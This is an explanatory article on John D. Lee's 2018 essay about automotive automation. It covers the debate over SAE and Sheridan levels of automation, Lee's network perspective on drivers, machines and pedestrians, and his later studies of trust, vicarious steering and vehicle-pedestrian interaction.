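# John D. Lee on Automotive Automation and Autonomy

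## Levels of automation and the dispute over them up to 2018

John D. Lee is an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who works in human factors, the study of how people and machines perform together. In 2018 he published a short essay, "Perspectives on Automotive Automation and Autonomy", in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. It was one of several replies to David Kaber, another human factors researcher, who wanted to repair the scale the field usually uses to describe automation, which has levels running from all-human to all-machine. Lee replied that a scale of "who does what" may not be enough for designing increasingly autonomous vehicles, and that designers must also consider how people and machines work together.

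### Dividing a task between person and machine

In 2004, Lee and Katrina See defined automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Designers often use function allocation, in which they break a task such as driving into parts and assign each part to a person or a machine. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, a paper from MIT's AgeLab, traces the levels of automation to this method and points out that the method keeps attention on just one person and one automated system.

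Paul Fitts and colleagues gave the method its best-known tool in 1951, a list of what people do better and what machines do better. In a 1978 MIT report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels at which a person and a computer could divide the work. At the lowest level, the person does everything. As the levels rise, the computer offers options, then recommends one, then acts if the person approves, and then acts unless the person stops it in time. Near the top, it acts first and reports only on request, and at the highest level it decides everything without involving the person.

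That scale describes authority over a decision, but most machines do more than decide. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separated four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, from manual to automatic. A collision warning, for instance, is highly automated in acquiring and analyzing information but leaves the braking to the driver. The researchers also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

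The practical hope behind this work was that if researchers could measure how people perform at each level, designers could look up the likely consequences before building anything. The measures were task performance, mental workload, and situation awareness, meaning how well a person knows what the system and its surroundings are doing. The 2018 dispute was about whether this hope was realistic.

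### The six SAE levels

The engineering society SAE International applied levels of automation to road vehicles in January 2014 with its standard J3016. In April 2021, SAE published the current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which it wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The British Standards Institution lists ISO's counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. The revision project began in August 2023, according to the German standards body DIN.

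Two ideas are central to the standard. One is the operational design domain, the set of conditions (road types, speeds, weather, places) for which engineers designed a feature. The other is the fallback, in which somebody or something has to keep driving or bring the vehicle to a safe stop when the system fails or leaves that domain.

| SAE level | What the person does | What the vehicle's system does |
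|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Does all the driving | May warn or briefly intervene in an emergency, but takes on no sustained part of the driving |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Does the rest of the driving, supervises the system and takes over at once when necessary | Either steers or controls speed, but not both |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | Watches the road, supervises the system and takes over at once when necessary | Steers and controls speed together |
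| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | Need not supervise, but must stay ready to take over on request or after an evident vehicle failure | Does all the driving within its domain and asks the person to take over in good time |
| 4: High Driving Automation | Rides as a passenger, or is not in the vehicle at all; need not respond to anything | Does all the driving within its domain and handles the fallback itself |
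| 5: Full Driving Automation | Same as at Level 4 | Does all the driving and the fallback wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

Levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars, so the same vehicle may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant and Level 4 valet parking. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) describes a revision that clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support.

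The manufacturer assigns the level based on its design intent, and no test can verify the level. Under the standard, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person ready to take over. A level therefore describes only what the user is supposed to do, while human factors researchers want to know what users actually do.

SAE's committee also insists that the levels are names, not ranks, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found that people still treat the levels as a ranking, which the numbering does little to discourage.

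### What would make a car autonomous

The committee recommends against the word "autonomous". Robotics researchers had long used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but in casual use it came to mean "automated". Some writers keep it for Level 5, others apply it at every level, and some US state laws define it as roughly Level 3 and above. The word also obscures whether a car relies on communication with outside parties. SAE International prefers "cooperative" for cars that do. In law, autonomy means self-government, which doesn't describe even the most advanced driving system, because it runs on algorithms and carries out its users' commands.

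Researchers have set different requirements for autonomy. *Although Autonomous Cars Are Not Yet Manufactured, Their Acceptance Already Is*, a paper from 2019, collects several of the stricter definitions. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues equated autonomy with self-sufficiency, an entity's ability to take care of itself. Michael Luck tied it to generating one's own goals. In a conceptual framework proposed in 2018, Kaber required an autonomous agent to be independent (it acts without outside help), viable (it can keep functioning in its environment) and self-governing (it directs its own conduct).

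The 2019 paper argues that no car on sale met these conditions and that probably none ever will. Cars depend on sensors, human-designed algorithms, roads, data connections and the behavior of other road users, and many need a person to monitor them. A car also does not choose its own goals, because it has to take its passengers from A to B. The paper gives the example of a shuttle in Las Vegas that its maker advertised as fully autonomous. It collided with a truck in 2017. City officials said the shuttle had done what it was supposed to do, because it registered the truck and stopped. The paper objects that an autonomous vehicle could have stopped earlier or tried to get out of the way, whereas here the safety operator on board pressed the emergency button.

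These arguments vary in strength. The one about monitoring is sound, because a car that needs a supervisor is not independent on any reasonable definition. It applies to everything at Levels 1 and 2, including new products. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is introducing a point-to-point driving system in California in December 2026, which the company offers as driver assistance.

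But the argument from dependence would also apply to human drivers, who rely on roads, signs, fuel and the predictable behavior of strangers. The argument from goals is weaker still, since a taxi driver goes where the passenger asks and nobody concludes that the driver lacks autonomy. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, makes the point more formally. He divides driving into a strategic part (where to go, and when), a tactical part (changing lanes, choosing a speed) and an operational part (steering and braking from moment to moment). Autonomy in a car concerns the tactical and operational parts, and the user still chooses the destination. He is answering an old industry joke that a truly autonomous car would take its owner to the beach when told to drive to work. He also argues that a data connection doesn't count against autonomy, because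 it makes no difference whether the state of a traffic light reaches the car by radio or by camera. However, he reserves "autonomous" for Level 5, because self-sufficiency suggests a car that can cope with all road conditions.

Research on human-robot interaction uses a looser standard, predominantly defining autonomy as the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention, according to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*. Waymo's driverless taxis have a good deal of this autonomy within the areas they serve. They are now common enough that San Francisco issued them 8,309 parking citations between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, a figure Walford takes from city data. These taxis would still fail Kaber's condition of self-government, as would a flawless Level 5 car. This suggests that the three conditions are indeed too strict for classifying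 vehicles and are more useful as a caution about what the word "autonomous" implies to a buyer.

### Kaber's case and the replies

Kaber, then at North Carolina State University, wrote the lead paper of the special issue. He had published a ten-level taxonomy with Mica Endsley in 1999. According to a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, carried by EE World Online, he acknowledged the conceptual criticisms that some levels should never be used, that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes, and that they do not address the right design question. He also granted that individual experiments had given conflicting results, and that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

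As a remedy, Kaber proposed that researchers describe in more detail how people respond at each level and build those descriptions into frameworks for design, an aim restated in his lecture slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019). For cars, this meant specifying how each division of work affects the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, in both normal and abnormal conditions. Kaber tried this on the SAE levels. At SAE's Level 3 the person need not supervise, but Kaber's version gives the person more to do, particularly in navigating, monitoring the surroundings and the system, and intervening. The reasoning is presumably that someone who must take over at short notice should already be paying attention.

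Sheridan, whose 1978 scale started this line of work, wrote that a science of function allocation for system design may be unachievable, and that the design of large systems will remain a matter "mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". That leaves the levels useful as vocabulary, but he doubted that any refinement would make them a source of predictions.

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies human interaction with autonomous systems, thought the levels were useful only for classification. She turned instead to Jens Rasmussen's scheme, which sorts behavior into skills, rules and knowledge, and added expertise to it. Keeping a car in its lane is a skill, stopping at a red light follows a rule, and working out what to do at a flooded junction takes knowledge-based reasoning. For her, the amount of uncertainty in a situation matters most. She argued that self-driving cars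 will be only partly capable and potentially very dangerous until they can handle uncertainty at least as well as people do wherever knowledge-based reasoning is necessary. The levels do not measure uncertainty, so two features at the same level may have to handle very different amounts of it.

Several commentators took positions closer to Kaber's. Endsley thought the levels were useful but wanted them to be one variable in a broader model of how people oversee automated systems. Christopher Wickens argued that the overall degree of automation emerges from the combination of stages and levels, and that the models need work to explain why human responses to it sometimes change abruptly. Catherine Burns, in *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), agreed with Kaber's paper but worried that the discipline was falling behind the technology. She called for richer models and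 more studies in the field.

Others wanted to start from something other than levels. According to Kaber's own summary of the issue, Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does what, whereas designers need to know who *can* do what, so that people and machines can swap work as conditions change. Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed starting from how people and machines depend on each other. Christopher Miller stressed the shared understanding that people and machines need to negotiate tasks, and Alex Kirlik stressed the shortcuts that operators invent once they use a system in practice. Lee's essay belongs with this second group.

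### Whether levels predict how people perform

The most damaging reply, Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, challenged the best evidence for the levels, a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. Jamieson and Skraaning drew on twenty years of experiments with realistic simulators of complex process control, in which they had found human factors models of little use for predicting performance.

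That analysis pooled 18 studies and found a trade-off, termed the lumberjack effect because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. With more automation, people performed better and felt less workload as long as the machine worked, but when it failed they did worse, and they had less situation awareness. If this holds generally, designers could use it as a rule.

But only four of the 18 studies had any participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning analyzed those four separately, using rank correlations, where 1 means that a measure rises consistently as automation increases, −1 that it falls consistently, and 0 that there is no consistent pattern. For airline pilots in a full simulator, routine performance rose with automation (a correlation of 1), as the model predicts. For air traffic controllers, all six measures were 0. A study of active-duty military personnel also found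 no consistent pattern, and in a study of military personnel working outside their expertise, routine performance tended to fall as automation increased (−0.816). In an experiment of Jamieson and Skraaning's own with licensed nuclear operators, situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the model predicts.

Five studies are a weak basis for any conclusion. The method ranks two conditions differently only if the difference between them is statistically significant, so a small study can produce a zero by missing a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves had doubts about the ranking method. The results do show that support for the model came overwhelmingly from students doing laboratory tasks that take a few hours to learn. The two critics accepted that levels may predict performance in such simple work. Driving falls between the two settings. Most drivers, like the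 students, have had little training with their car's automation, but a road is far less orderly than a laboratory task.

Experience in industry pointed the same way. A 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Jamieson and Skraaning quote, found that several airlines had begun by giving their pilots rigidly defined levels of automation. After using them in training and operations, the airlines concluded that the definitions assumed a ranking that does not exist. Pilots switch the autopilot, flight director, autothrottle and flight management system on and off in different combinations, many of which have no obvious rank. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. In oil drilling, a Schlumberger software architect who had spent several meetings reviewing the levels with colleagues asked at a 2014 engineers' workshop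 whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody did.

Kaber answered such criticism by arguing that the levels are "handy" and that designers should not discard them before they have a replacement. He could also point to SAE's adoption of a taxonomy as a sign of their value. Jamieson and Skraaning asked how handy a model can be if it predicts poorly, especially in safety-critical design. They also rejected the demand for a replacement, arguing that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep a theory the evidence does not support. They thought finer levels would not help either, because the fault probably lay in the concept and not in a shortage of data. Their case is stronger on prediction, but Kaber's holds up better for communication, where engineers and regulators need some common vocabulary, even a crude one.

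The argument over prediction continued after the special issue. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning reported their nuclear experiment in full. Licensed crews had performed realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. Situation awareness rose with automation, and the expected effects on workload and performance during failures did not appear.

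Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They conceded that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, but denied that the new experiment tested their model. Their best objection is that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, whereas in the simulator a plant valve failed to close while the automated system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. It would be no surprise if a working system helped people handle a broken valve. They added that the awareness measure captured whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values; that the study had no measure of routine performance for comparison; and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect an effect. They also noted that the operators' own ratings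 of feeling "out of the loop" did follow the model. They called the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their skeptical conclusion.

The experiment did not refute the lumberjack effect, but the effect is still an uncertain basis for a design rule, because designers of safety-critical systems who rely on it are extrapolating from laboratory results.

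Kaber moved somewhat closer to his critics' view. In his 2019 slides, he treated the levels as one tool among many. Designers would use them early on to sketch feasible divisions of work, then use other methods, including Lee's, for detailed design and testing. He also noted that the SAE levels of the time did not address safety. He warned that automation that handles minor hazards gives people less practice at driving, so their skill at handling serious hazards may fade faster than engineers can automate that task.

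Lee's claim that the levels have no ready replacement has held up fairly well. Kim and colleagues later reviewed the criticisms of J3016 and several proposed alternatives, and concluded that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to propose.

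## What Lee argued in 2018

Lee presented the levels alongside a second way of describing an automated vehicle, rather than proposing a better scale. He argued that designers may do better with several perspectives than with one. This account of the essay is based on Lee's slides and on authors who quote or restate it.

### Two ways to describe an automated car

In *Trust, Control, and Communication in the Transport Network*, a set of slides from 2019, Lee reproduced the essay's diagram under the heading "Singular and Networked Automation". One half shows the levels of automation perspective and contains only a driver and an "automation element". *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* restates the essay and gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead. A designer who takes this view starts with function allocation,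 then studies how one driver manages with one function. Lee called this the perspective of "who does what".

The other half of the diagram is the network perspective. It still includes the driver, but it has several automated functions instead of one, along with "multi-mode automation", which behaves differently in each mode. It also includes external operators, other road users and other automated vehicles outside the car. The designer's question becomes "how to work together".

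Modes matter because a car's automation changes during a trip. Drivers turn features on and off, and some features turn off automatically when conditions are unsuitable. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), a simulator study, argues that the automation operating at a given moment is more relevant to everyday safety than the car's fixed SAE level.

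Function allocation treats driving as a fixed set of tasks, so the person gives up whatever tasks the machine takes on. The network perspective instead treats it as a joint activity, in which a machine can do more without the people around it having less to do.

### The work that automation creates

That last point is Lee's central objection to the levels. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, quote him as calling it an "illusion" that designers can succeed by simply giving machines the functions people once performed. He wrote that such assignments "create new functions for the people who are left to manage the automation".

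The AgeLab paper lists five jobs for a driver without automation: controlling speed, steering, watching the surroundings, watching the vehicle, and responding in an emergency. At Level 2 the automation takes over speed and steering, but the driver must also check how it is performing, respond to its messages, and decide whether conditions are suitable for using it. The driver then has six jobs instead of five. At Level 4 the driver only decides when to use the system. Even at Level 5, according to the paper, somebody may supervise from outside the vehicle.

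The number of jobs doesn't measure effort, and a long highway drive may well be less tiring at Level 2. But the new jobs require different skills. A supervisor has to interpret the displays, know what each function can do in which situation, judge whether to let it continue, and stay attentive while nothing happens. The supervisor also has to stay skilled enough at driving to take over when the automation fails.

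The driver's tasks also overlap with the machine's. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver is responsible for spotting hazards and responding to them by steering or braking, but Level 2 also assigns steering and braking to the machine.

Canellas and Haga connect Lee's objection to an older criticism of "leftover allocation", in which engineers automate whatever the technology permits and leave the rest to people, whether or not it makes a sensible job. They compare the Level 2 driver to a member of a two-person team whose partner alone has the instructions for the assignment. At some point the partner may stop without notice, and the driver must then finish the work immediately. If the team fails, the driver is entirely at fault.

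Before Lee, Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem in 1983, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had raised it in 2000. J3016 also reflects it, since its definition of Level 2 makes the driver responsible for supervising the system and even for deciding when to switch it on or off. The definition leaves open whether people can do all this and what the car should provide to help them. The objection is therefore stronger against a designer who treats the level as a finished division of labor than against the standard as a way of classifying features.

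### Trucks and a robot vacuum cleaner

Lee made the same argument about freight in *The Role of People in Increasingly Autonomous Truck Systems*, an undated set of slides. He starts from the claim that automation changes people's roles and the errors that occur, but does not eliminate people or errors. He points out that truck drivers do more than drive. For example, a truck that steers itself down the highway still needs somebody to check the load or deal with the warehouse staff.

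On a slide about errors, he listed the 37,461 road deaths in the United States in 2016, the figure of 94% for human error, and some familiar causes (alcohol, speeding, distraction, drowsiness). The same slide had the heading "Automation-related Fatalities?" but gave no number for it. The 94% does not show that removing the driver would prevent nearly all of these deaths, or even that automated trucks would be much safer, though they could be. It covers only the mistakes drivers make, and leaves out both the crashes they avoid and the mistakes that programmers, maintenance crews and remote staff would make in a more automated system.

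Lee's most everyday example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that he calls "autonomous", in quotation marks. He says that it is rude to bystanders and "dutifully attempts the impossible", and that the home needs adjusting to suit it, with unintended rearrangements causing trouble. He concludes that the machine changes his role in cleaning but does not replace him.

The Roomba would rank high on a scale of who does what, because it does all the vacuuming, but the scale would leave out the owner's work of picking up cables beforehand and freeing the machine from under the sofa. Each complaint has a counterpart on the road. The bystander corresponds to a pedestrian, the adjustments to the home to clear lane markings, and the moved chair to a construction site. The comparison has limits, though. Most owners presumably find that the Roomba saves them work overall, so the example supports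 the claim that work changes but not the stronger claim that it doesn't shrink. Also, a truck that attempts the impossible might do harm, unlike a stuck vacuum cleaner.

In the truck slides, Lee then moves from the single vehicle to traffic. He describes driving as social interaction and congestion as a disruption in a network of drivers and vehicles, citing a 2014 study by Chen and colleagues of how drivers' characteristics affect waves of stop-and-go traffic. He also compares such disruptions to market "glitches", presumably the sudden swings when automated traders react to one another. Another slide shows a network inside the vehicle itself. Extending the argument to traffic is useful because a jam can arise from vehicles reacting to each other even when none has malfunctioned, and no level assigned to an individual truck would reveal this.

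### Where growing autonomy comes in

Lee's diagram uses the label "increasingly autonomous system" for a vehicle whose automated functions together act with growing independence. The phrase was already in use in aviation, where the National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) applied it to systems that can perform more complex tasks, for longer, with substantially less human intervention and sometimes at a distance. Lee contrasts two descriptions of a vehicle, either of which can apply to the same car.

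The choice of description matters more as vehicles become more independent. A human driver does many things besides moving the car, such as waving a pedestrian across or working out what a police officer wants. When the driver does less, these encounters still happen, but the pedestrian has to deal with the vehicle, or the vehicle has to call a remote operator. A scale of levels shows only the driver's share falling toward zero. At zero, the scale describes almost nothing more about people, although a driverless taxi encounters hundreds of them every day. In his 2019 slides, Lee calls attention to "incidental users", people affected by a vehicle's automation who never chose to use it.

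His conclusion about the levels was nevertheless cautious. In the passages that EE World Online quotes, he wrote that the framework "may not be sufficient for many systems". Replying to Kaber, who wanted to refine the framework, he wrote that designers might gain more from adding other perspectives. Neither remark implies that the levels are useless, and for a single driver using one function on a quiet highway, they might be nearly all a designer needs.

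### An illustration: one car and one pedestrian

The following example does not come from Lee. A car is driving down a city street with adaptive cruise control and lane centering switched on. Another automated car ahead of it is about to turn off the street. A pedestrian is waiting at a crosswalk just beyond the turn.

In terms of levels of automation, this is a Level 2 car. That description includes two parties, the driver and the driving automation, and the only link between them is that the driver supervises the automation and takes over when necessary. It correctly implies that the driver must notice the pedestrian and brake, but it does not include the pedestrian.

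The network description has seven parties: the driver, the cruise control, the lane centering, the software that manages their modes, a remote operator, the pedestrian and the other automated car. Seven parties make 21 possible pairs, from the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The remote operator is more typical of a robotaxi than of a private car, but one company could offer both. *Toward AI standardization* (2025) distinguishes remote driving, where the operator fully or partly controls the vehicle, from remote assistance, where the operator only gives guidance, such as confirming a decision. In both cases the operator first needs time to understand the situation.

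Many of the 21 pairs hardly matter here. The remote operator has little to do with the lane centering, for instance. These are the ones a designer would want to examine:

| Link | What the designer needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Cruise control and pedestrian | Does the function react to people on foot, or only to vehicles? |
| Cruise control and the other automated car | What does the function do when the car ahead turns off and the lane is clear? |
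| Driver and cruise control | Does the driver know what the function can and cannot detect? |
| Driver and lane centering | How strongly does the steering resist if the driver swerves around the pedestrian? |
| Driver and mode manager | If the driver brakes, which functions switch off, and how does the driver find out? |
| Driver and pedestrian | Can the pedestrian tell whether the driver is paying attention? |
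| Driver and remote operator | Could each of them assume that the other is dealing with the problem? |

The links are most revealing when considered together. Suppose the cruise control reacts only to vehicles. The car ahead slows for its turn, so the cruise control slows too. The pedestrian takes this to mean the car is yielding and steps out. The driver also sees the car slowing and assumes it has detected the pedestrian. Then the car ahead turns off, and the cruise control accelerates back to its set speed.

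Every function has worked as its engineers intended. An explanation based on the level of automation would say only that the driver failed to supervise. The network description shows that the car's slowing misled two people at once, which suggests specific remedies. The engineers could make the cruise control detect pedestrians, delay its return to speed near a crosswalk, or have the display show which objects the cruise control is responding to.

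The pedestrian's mistake is natural because drivers often and reliably signal that they are yielding by stopping short of the crosswalk. Toyota's *A Systems Approach to Interactions Between Driving Automation and People* summarizes this finding, which came from observations of real traffic in a joint project with the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Lee therefore separates control that achieves a goal from control that signals intent to others. Function allocation would treat braking as one task and assign it to the machine. But if the machine brakes only to keep its distance, neither the driver nor the machine is signaling intent.

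### The price of a larger picture

A network is harder to specify than a level because it has no obvious boundary. The example could also have included a cyclist, the traffic signal or the engineers who update the software. An eighth party would raise the number of possible pairs from 21 to 28. Each of the two functions can be on or off, which gives four combinations of modes and up to 84 cases for the original seven parties. No team will test all of them with real people. Lee's diagram is a good reminder of who might be involved, but it has no rule for deciding which links to drop, so the designer has to judge.

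Measurement is also more difficult. Experimenters can compare two levels of automation while holding everything else constant, and the disputed findings on the levels came from studies of this kind. It is less clear what they should vary in a network. Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint that the levels predict performance poorly could also apply to Lee's approach, since a map of links by itself does not predict how well people will perform. The map can direct attention to places where something might go wrong. *Distributed situation awareness and vehicle automation*, a chapter in a handbook that Lee co-edited, takes a similar approach to the fatal collision between an Uber test vehicle and a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, considering what the human and nonhuman agents needed to know and how they had to interact. Analysis is easier after a crash, though, because the crash has already revealed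 which links mattered.

Part of the difficulty for regulators is that a manufacturer can declare a feature's level and answer for its design, but can't train pedestrians or specify how another company's car behaves. A duty to make the whole network safe would therefore be hard to assign to anybody. A rule also needs categories that people can remember. Even the AgeLab paper, which sets out Lee's broader perspective, recommends just two words for consumers, "driving" and "riding".

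Some of Lee's concerns can be addressed without a network. Tracking the automation level from moment to moment, as the 2025 simulator study suggests, would account for features that switch on and off while keeping a simple scale. It would still leave out the pedestrian and the remote operator.

In his 2019 slides, Kaber proposed using both descriptions at different points in the design process. Engineers would first divide the work by levels, then use what he calls Lee's "network analysis" to identify the range of road conditions, the connections between agents, and the places where agents compete for something, such as a position in a lane. They would refine the result with data from prototypes. They could return to the analysis when revising an older model, because by then there would be more automated vehicles around it. In the crosswalk example, engineers would use the level to establish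 early on that the driver has to supervise, then use the network analysis to test whether a driver could realistically do so on that street.

Lee has since taken much the same position. *Workshop to Go Beyond Levels of Automation* (Boyle, van Nes and colleagues, 2024), a proposal he co-authored, describes the SAE levels as having limited use for framing research questions about behavior. It offers a "complementary framework" meant to cover how people and automation interact, how their capabilities differ, and whether users' expectations match what the system can do.

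## Lee's later studies of drivers, passengers and pedestrians

In his 2019 talk, Lee used the network diagram to organize his own research. Before each group of studies, he showed the diagram again with one part enlarged: first the driver of a partly automated car, then a person riding in a fully automated one, then the people outside. He also covered public opinion, although the diagram doesn't include people who are far from the vehicle. The studies share the theme of trust, which he had worked on since the early 1990s.

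### Appropriate trust

The theory behind the studies comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), in which Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Lee and See treat reliance as a behavior. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but a driver might trust the cruise control and still leave it off because a short trip isn't worth the effort of setting it.

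Trust is appropriate when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

On a graph of trust against capability, good calibration is a diagonal line, with overtrust above it and distrust below. Lee and See add two finer requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. A driver has poor resolution if they trust a steering system almost as much in roadworks as on a clear highway, even though it performs far worse in roadworks. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Both are hard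 to achieve in a car with several functions that switch on and off during a trip.

### Steering a car that steers itself

Owners' manuals try to prevent overtrust by telling drivers that they remain responsible. In *Moving Into the Loop*, Alsaid, Lee and Price (2020) tested whether the car's movements could do more to prevent it. They studied what they call vicarious steering, in which drivers turn the wheel without affecting the car while the automation is in control.

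The participants were 32 women and 32 men aged 25 to 55. Some had a car that kept to the center of its lane. Others had a car with an "adaptive" algorithm, which made it drift across the center when there was a latent hazard (one that might develop but had not yet). The researchers also told some drivers that they were primarily responsible for the driving, and others that the automation was. Each driver experienced one of the four combinations.

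The adaptive algorithm increased vicarious steering (*p* < .001). The instructions made no detectable difference (*p* = .67), and the algorithm had much the same effect whichever instruction drivers had received (*p* = .75 for the interaction). With 64 people across four conditions, the experiment could have been too small to detect a small effect of the instructions. Even so, the results suggest that designers who want attentive drivers should put more effort into how the car moves than into how the instructions are worded.

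This method is limited because the car can drift only in response to hazards it has detected, and the dangerous ones are often those it has missed. A driver who learns to watch for the drift might take a steady course as proof that the road is clear.

Drivers who steered vicariously also looked at the road more and took over more often, but they drove worse immediately after taking over. They may have taken over in harder situations, or the steering wheel's position may not have matched the car's path, so that the car lurched when their steering took effect. In the second case, engineers would need to design the car to hand over steering gradually.

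In the talk, Lee presented vicarious steering as an indicator of trust, but the published article describes it as an indicator of engagement. The article's wording is safer because someone might turn the wheel out of distrust or to stay involved.

UW-Madison's *What were they thinking?* describes a 2026 study by three of Lee's Wisconsin colleagues, Yinsu Zhang, Ranjana Mehta and Tony McDonald. They tracked drivers' gaze and brain activity in simulated driving and asked the drivers how much they trusted the car. Drivers who chose to take over reported lower trust and looked more at the control that disengages the automation. But the researchers could not use the gaze and brain data to predict who would take over.

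### Passengers who press the pedals

For fully automated cars, Lee was more concerned about undertrust and discomfort. For *Assessing Drivers' Trust of Automated Vehicle Driving Styles*, he, Liu, Domeyer and DinparastDjadid put people in a driving simulator whose car drove itself in an aggressive, moderate or conservative style. The car took them through four types of intersection, with or without a stop sign and with or without crossing traffic. Participants pressed the brake or the accelerator to show they were dissatisfied.

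Pedal data are awkward to analyze because people often don't press at all. An ordinary average would mix up two different things, so the researchers used a two-part model. One part estimates how likely a person is to press the pedal, and the other estimates how far the person presses it, given that they do. The average is the product of the two:

average pressure = probability of pressing × average pressure when pressing

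Suppose half the passengers in one car press the brake a fifth of the way down, while a tenth of the passengers in another press it to the floor. The average press is the same in both (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1), but the first car mildly bothers many people and the second alarms a few. The model is also "mixed", meaning it allows for some people being more willing than others to press a pedal.

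The conservative style made people press the accelerator more often and harder, and the aggressive style did the same for the brake. The difference between the car's style and a participant's own affected how often the participant braked but had little effect on how hard. This gives designers a reason to offer more than one driving style, or to let the car learn its passenger's preference. A questionnaire after the trip might reveal that a passenger was uneasy, but the pedal presses also reveal when and at which intersection.

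It is doubtful that all of this reflects trust. A passenger who brakes may well fear that the car will not stop, but one who presses the accelerator may trust the car completely and simply be bored. An engineer who treated both as distrust could make a safe car more aggressive in an attempt to increase trust.

### Pedestrians and other incidental users

Incidental users such as pedestrians have no pedal to press, and communicating with them is an old problem. In *Vehicle Automation–Other Road User Communication and Coordination*, Domeyer, Lee and Toyoda (2020) recall that when cars first appeared in the early 1900s, poor communication between drivers and everyone else provoked resistance. Reducing the harm required new infrastructure, vehicle designs and social norms.

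People now communicate on the road mostly through movement and position, and less through waving or eye contact. A driver who is about to go often inches forward. Toyota, where Domeyer works, reported in 2020 that drivers typically begin to stop earlier and farther away for a pedestrian than for a stop sign, which shows the pedestrian that they intend to stop. A car that brakes the same way for both would stop in time, but it would not give pedestrians this signal.

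Domeyer, Lee and colleagues then measured how much drivers and pedestrians affect each other. In *Interdependence in Vehicle-Pedestrian Encounters and its Implications for Vehicle Automation* (2020), they modeled encounters in which the driver yielded, using each party's speed and distance at the start to explain how long each one waited. Noonan, Gershon and colleagues followed up in *Interdependence of driver and pedestrian behavior in naturalistic roadway negotiations* (2022) with 228 encounters from recordings of everyday driving, using how much each party's speed varied during the encounter as their predictor.

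The second study used an actor-partner model, which has one equation for each person:

driver's wait = *a* × driver's behavior + *b* × pedestrian's behavior

pedestrian's wait = *c* × pedestrian's behavior + *d* × driver's behavior

The coefficients *a* and *c* measure how people affect their own waiting time, and *b* and *d* measure how they affect the other person's. The two people are negotiating if *b* and *d* both differ from zero, and are merely near each other if both are zero. The full model also included factors such as group size and whether there was a vehicle ahead.

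| Place | Domeyer, Lee and colleagues: conditions at the start | Noonan and colleagues: changes of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Away from intersections or marked crossings | Pedestrians' own speed and distance affected their wait | Each affected the other |
| Crossings without a signal or stop sign | Pedestrians affected the driver's wait | Pedestrians affected the driver's wait, with no significant effect the other way |
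| Stop signs (and, in the second study, traffic lights) | Each affected only their own wait | Neither significantly affected the other |

The studies' categories do not correspond exactly, but their results match in the second and third rows. They differ in the first, possibly because of what each study measured. Domeyer, Lee and colleagues found that starting conditions were generally poor predictors, and suspected that what people do during the encounter matters more. Speed changes capture some of that behavior, but they are a slightly circular measure because anyone who stops to wait has changed speed.

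The results suggest that an automated car can rely on the rules at a stop sign, but on an unmarked stretch of road it has to respond to a pedestrian who speeds up or hesitates. However, the first study has a serious limitation because it includes only drivers who yielded, so it can't show how encounters go wrong when a driver doesn't.

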